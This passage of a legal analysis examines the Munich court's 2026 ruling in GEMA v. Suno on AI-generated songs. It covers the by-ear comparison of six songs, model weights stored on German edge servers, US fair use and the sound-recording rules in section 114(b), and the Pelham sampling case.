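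GEMA lost one claim because Suno's output varied. It had argued that Suno made the songs available on demand, but the judges held that a user who may need 176 attempts cannot get a song at a time of their choosing. GEMA won instead under a broader right of communication to the public, because the judges thought it was enough that so many people used the service.

*German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union newsletter the Freelance, overstates the conflict between the two rulings when it says that the comparison with MP3s and JPEGs directly contradicted the English ruling against Getty. The English judge had no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorized a Getty photograph, while the Munich judges had six songs as evidence.

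### Comparing the songs by ear

At the hearing in March 2026, the judges played all the originals and outputs. They also compared the musical notes, mostly using transcriptions by GEMA's expert. They declined to appoint their own expert because the test is what an average listener recognizes, and they considered themselves average listeners.

Anyone may use familiar chord progressions and simple rhythms, so the judges first identified what was original in each song. They then asked whether the output recognizably repeated at least one of those original elements. An output can therefore infringe even if it sounds different overall or has some wrong notes.

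*Atemlos* was the clearest case. The output had the same key, tempo and four-part structure as the original, and its chorus phrases also ended on a minor chord, where German pop would normally resolve to a major one. The output for *Forever Young* doubled the beat and left out the trumpet solo, but the notes of the verse hardly changed.

*Rasputin* was a harder case because part of its verse closely resembles a Turkish folk song, *Kâtibim*. A model could have learned that tune elsewhere, just as MGM could have taken its plot from the trial of Madeleine Smith. The judges therefore looked for the original combination of the folk-like verse and a newly written chorus, and found it in the output. The output's chorus had a different melody, but it sounded like a second, lower voice accompanying the original tune in an identical rhythm.

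The case for copying seems weakest for *Daddy Cool*. The output had a sparser version of the famous bass riff with some of its chords changed, and its string parts shared little more than their role and character with the original's. The judges relied mainly on the question and answer between a low male voice and a choir, which the output kept with a similar melody. A composer who borrowed only that exchange could fairly argue that they had taken just an idea.

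Their reasoning was again weaker when they counted the cool synthesizer sound of *Big in Japan* and *Forever Young* as part of the resemblance. GEMA's prompts had asked for 1980s synth pop, so that sound is little evidence of what the model retained. The melodies were enough to establish the resemblance without it.

### A copy on German servers

Suno is based in the United States and trained its model there. It might have escaped the claim about its model if it had kept the weights abroad, as Stability did with DreamStudio. But Suno wanted songs to start playing before they were fully generated. To cut the delay, it stored the model on edge servers, which are close to users, and some of these were in Germany. German copyright law applied to that storage because it took place in Germany.

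After the hearing, Suno said it no longer kept any model weights in Germany. The judges refused to consider this statement because it came too late. They added that removing the weights would not have removed the risk of repetition, since Suno had not promised to pay a penalty if it put them back.

A company can therefore avoid this part of the ruling by using different data centers, though its service would be slower. It would probably still face the claims over outputs. The judges found copies of the generated songs in the working memory of users' devices as well as on the edge servers, and held Suno responsible for those copies because the prompts had not determined the music.

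### American fair use in a German court

GEMA also sued over the copies Suno had made in America for training. German law lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer in a single court. When the government proposed the rule in 1962, it gave the example of a traveling promoter who infringes in one town after another. The Munich judges applied the rule to Suno's copying in America, which EU rules on conflicts of law required them to judge under American copyright law.

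The court assessed fair use without an expert, using American statutes and decisions and the library of a Max Planck Institute in Munich. All four fair use factors went against Suno, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz's summary, *GEMA v. Suno* (2026). The outputs mattered most. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had accepted fair use where nobody had shown that the models gave users substantial parts of the books. Suno's users could get recognizable versions of the songs, which serve the same purpose as the originals, listening. The court also held it against Suno that it had got around YouTube's barrier.

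The judges reasoned that a service with 2.2 million visitors in a month harms the market even if only one prompt in 176 produces a close copy. This assumes that visitors type in the complete lyrics of famous songs. Some do, and GEMA pointed to YouTube tutorials that explain how, but nobody had counted how many. However, Suno had the burden of proof and offered little evidence. The judges cited a post by one of Suno's investors, who said she now did most of her listening on Suno.

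The judges left open whether weights are copies under American law, because GEMA's claim under that law covered only the training copies. American courts do not have to follow the ruling. The judges ordered Suno to stop copying the six works in the United States for training, but GEMA would need an American court to enforce the order there.

The judgment was not yet final in mid-August 2026, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz. *GEMA v Suno* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bristows, notes that Suno could appeal. Meanwhile, GEMA can enforce the four bans if it posts security of €150,000 for each ban. The judges again declined to refer questions to the Court of Justice.

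### The tune and the recording

Lou Bega's refrain loops a riff from a 1949 recording by Pérez Prado. Suno's output contained no sounds from that recording, but the judges said this made no difference because GEMA was suing over the refrain as a composition. If the owner of Prado's recording had sued over the recording, the absence of its sounds would have decided the case.

Under section 114(b) of Title 17 of the US Code, a record company's right to control copying covers only copies that "directly or indirectly recapture the actual sounds fixed in the recording". It does not extend to "an independent fixation of other sounds", even when those sounds imitate the original. A cover band that closely imitates a hit recording therefore has to pay the songwriter but not the record company.

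Under that rule, Suno's version of *Forever Young* would expose the company to a claim by Alphaville's songwriters but probably not by their record company, as long as the voice and instruments were newly generated. If the model can produce nothing closer to the recording than a soundalike, its weights may be a copy of the composition but not of the recording, even though Suno trained on the recording.

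The law is less clear when a generator reproduces a recording almost exactly. Suno could argue that all its outputs are independent fixations because its software computes every sound afresh. But a computer also computes the sound when it plays an MP3, and MP3.com lost on very similar facts. The word "indirectly" should cover a model that has memorized a recording slice by slice and outputs much the same slices. A model that has kept only the melody and the general sound of such singers is closer to the cover band.

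A court could tell a copied recording from a new performance by looking for details that only a copy would share, such as the exact timing of every consonant, a breath in the same place or a noise in the studio. The transcriptions used in Munich would not help, because written notes leave out these details.

Section 114(b) also helps explain why the American suits focus on training. Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in a Massachusetts federal court in June 2024 for copying their recordings to train its model. They cited outputs that resembled famous songs mainly as evidence that the originals were in the training set, and in 2025 they added a claim over stream-ripping. Warner settled that November and licensed its music to Suno. Universal and Sony were still suing when Bristows wrote its summary.

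The companies' case will depend largely on fair use, where the rule on imitations matters again. They can argue that a flood of cheap soundalikes destroys the market for their recordings, and the judge in *Kadrey* thought that competition from outputs that are not copies could count against fair use. Suno can answer that Congress deliberately left imitation free, so the effects of imitation should not count against a company that makes it easier. That answer is reasonable but not conclusive, because a cover band can imitate recordings without first copying millions of them.

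The musicians in *Justice v. Uncharted Labs* made a more direct argument, that Udio's outputs were derivative works of their recordings. A New York judge dismissed that theory in May 2026. Section 114(b) makes it hard to sustain, because the right to make derivative works from a recording covers only works that rearrange, remix or otherwise alter its actual sounds. A musician therefore has to show that the output contains those sounds.

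### Two seconds of Kraftwerk

European record companies also own a separate right in their recordings. The leading case on this right concerns a 1997 rap song in which the producer Moses Pelham looped about two seconds of rhythm from *Metall auf Metall*, a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk. Two members of the band sued.

In *Pelham* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a record producer can forbid the use of even a very short sample, unless the new artist has changed it so much that listeners can't recognize it by ear. The court ruled on the dispute again in April 2026, this time on whether the sample could count as a pastiche.

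American appeals courts disagree about samples that short. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held in 2005 that sampling a recording without a license infringes no matter how little the artist takes. The Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that a horn note of less than a quarter of a second in Madonna's *Vogue* was too trivial to infringe. Neither decision binds the Massachusetts court hearing the case against Suno.

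The Munich judges took the test from *Pelham*, whether an average listener can recognize the material, and applied it to melodies. They could do so because claims over melodies and claims over recordings both involve listening, but recognition proves less in a claim over a recording. Pelham had undoubtedly taken his two seconds from Kraftwerk's record. If he had hired a drummer to play the same rhythm on sheet metal, listeners might still have recognized it, even though he would have used none of Kraftwerk's recorded sounds.

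A European record company suing over a generated song would face the same difficulty. It could rely on the InfoSoc Directive's wide reproduction right, which record producers have as well as authors, and two seconds of copied sound can be enough. But it would still have to show that the sounds came from its recording. A matching melody would not prove that, because any band that covers the song plays the same notes.
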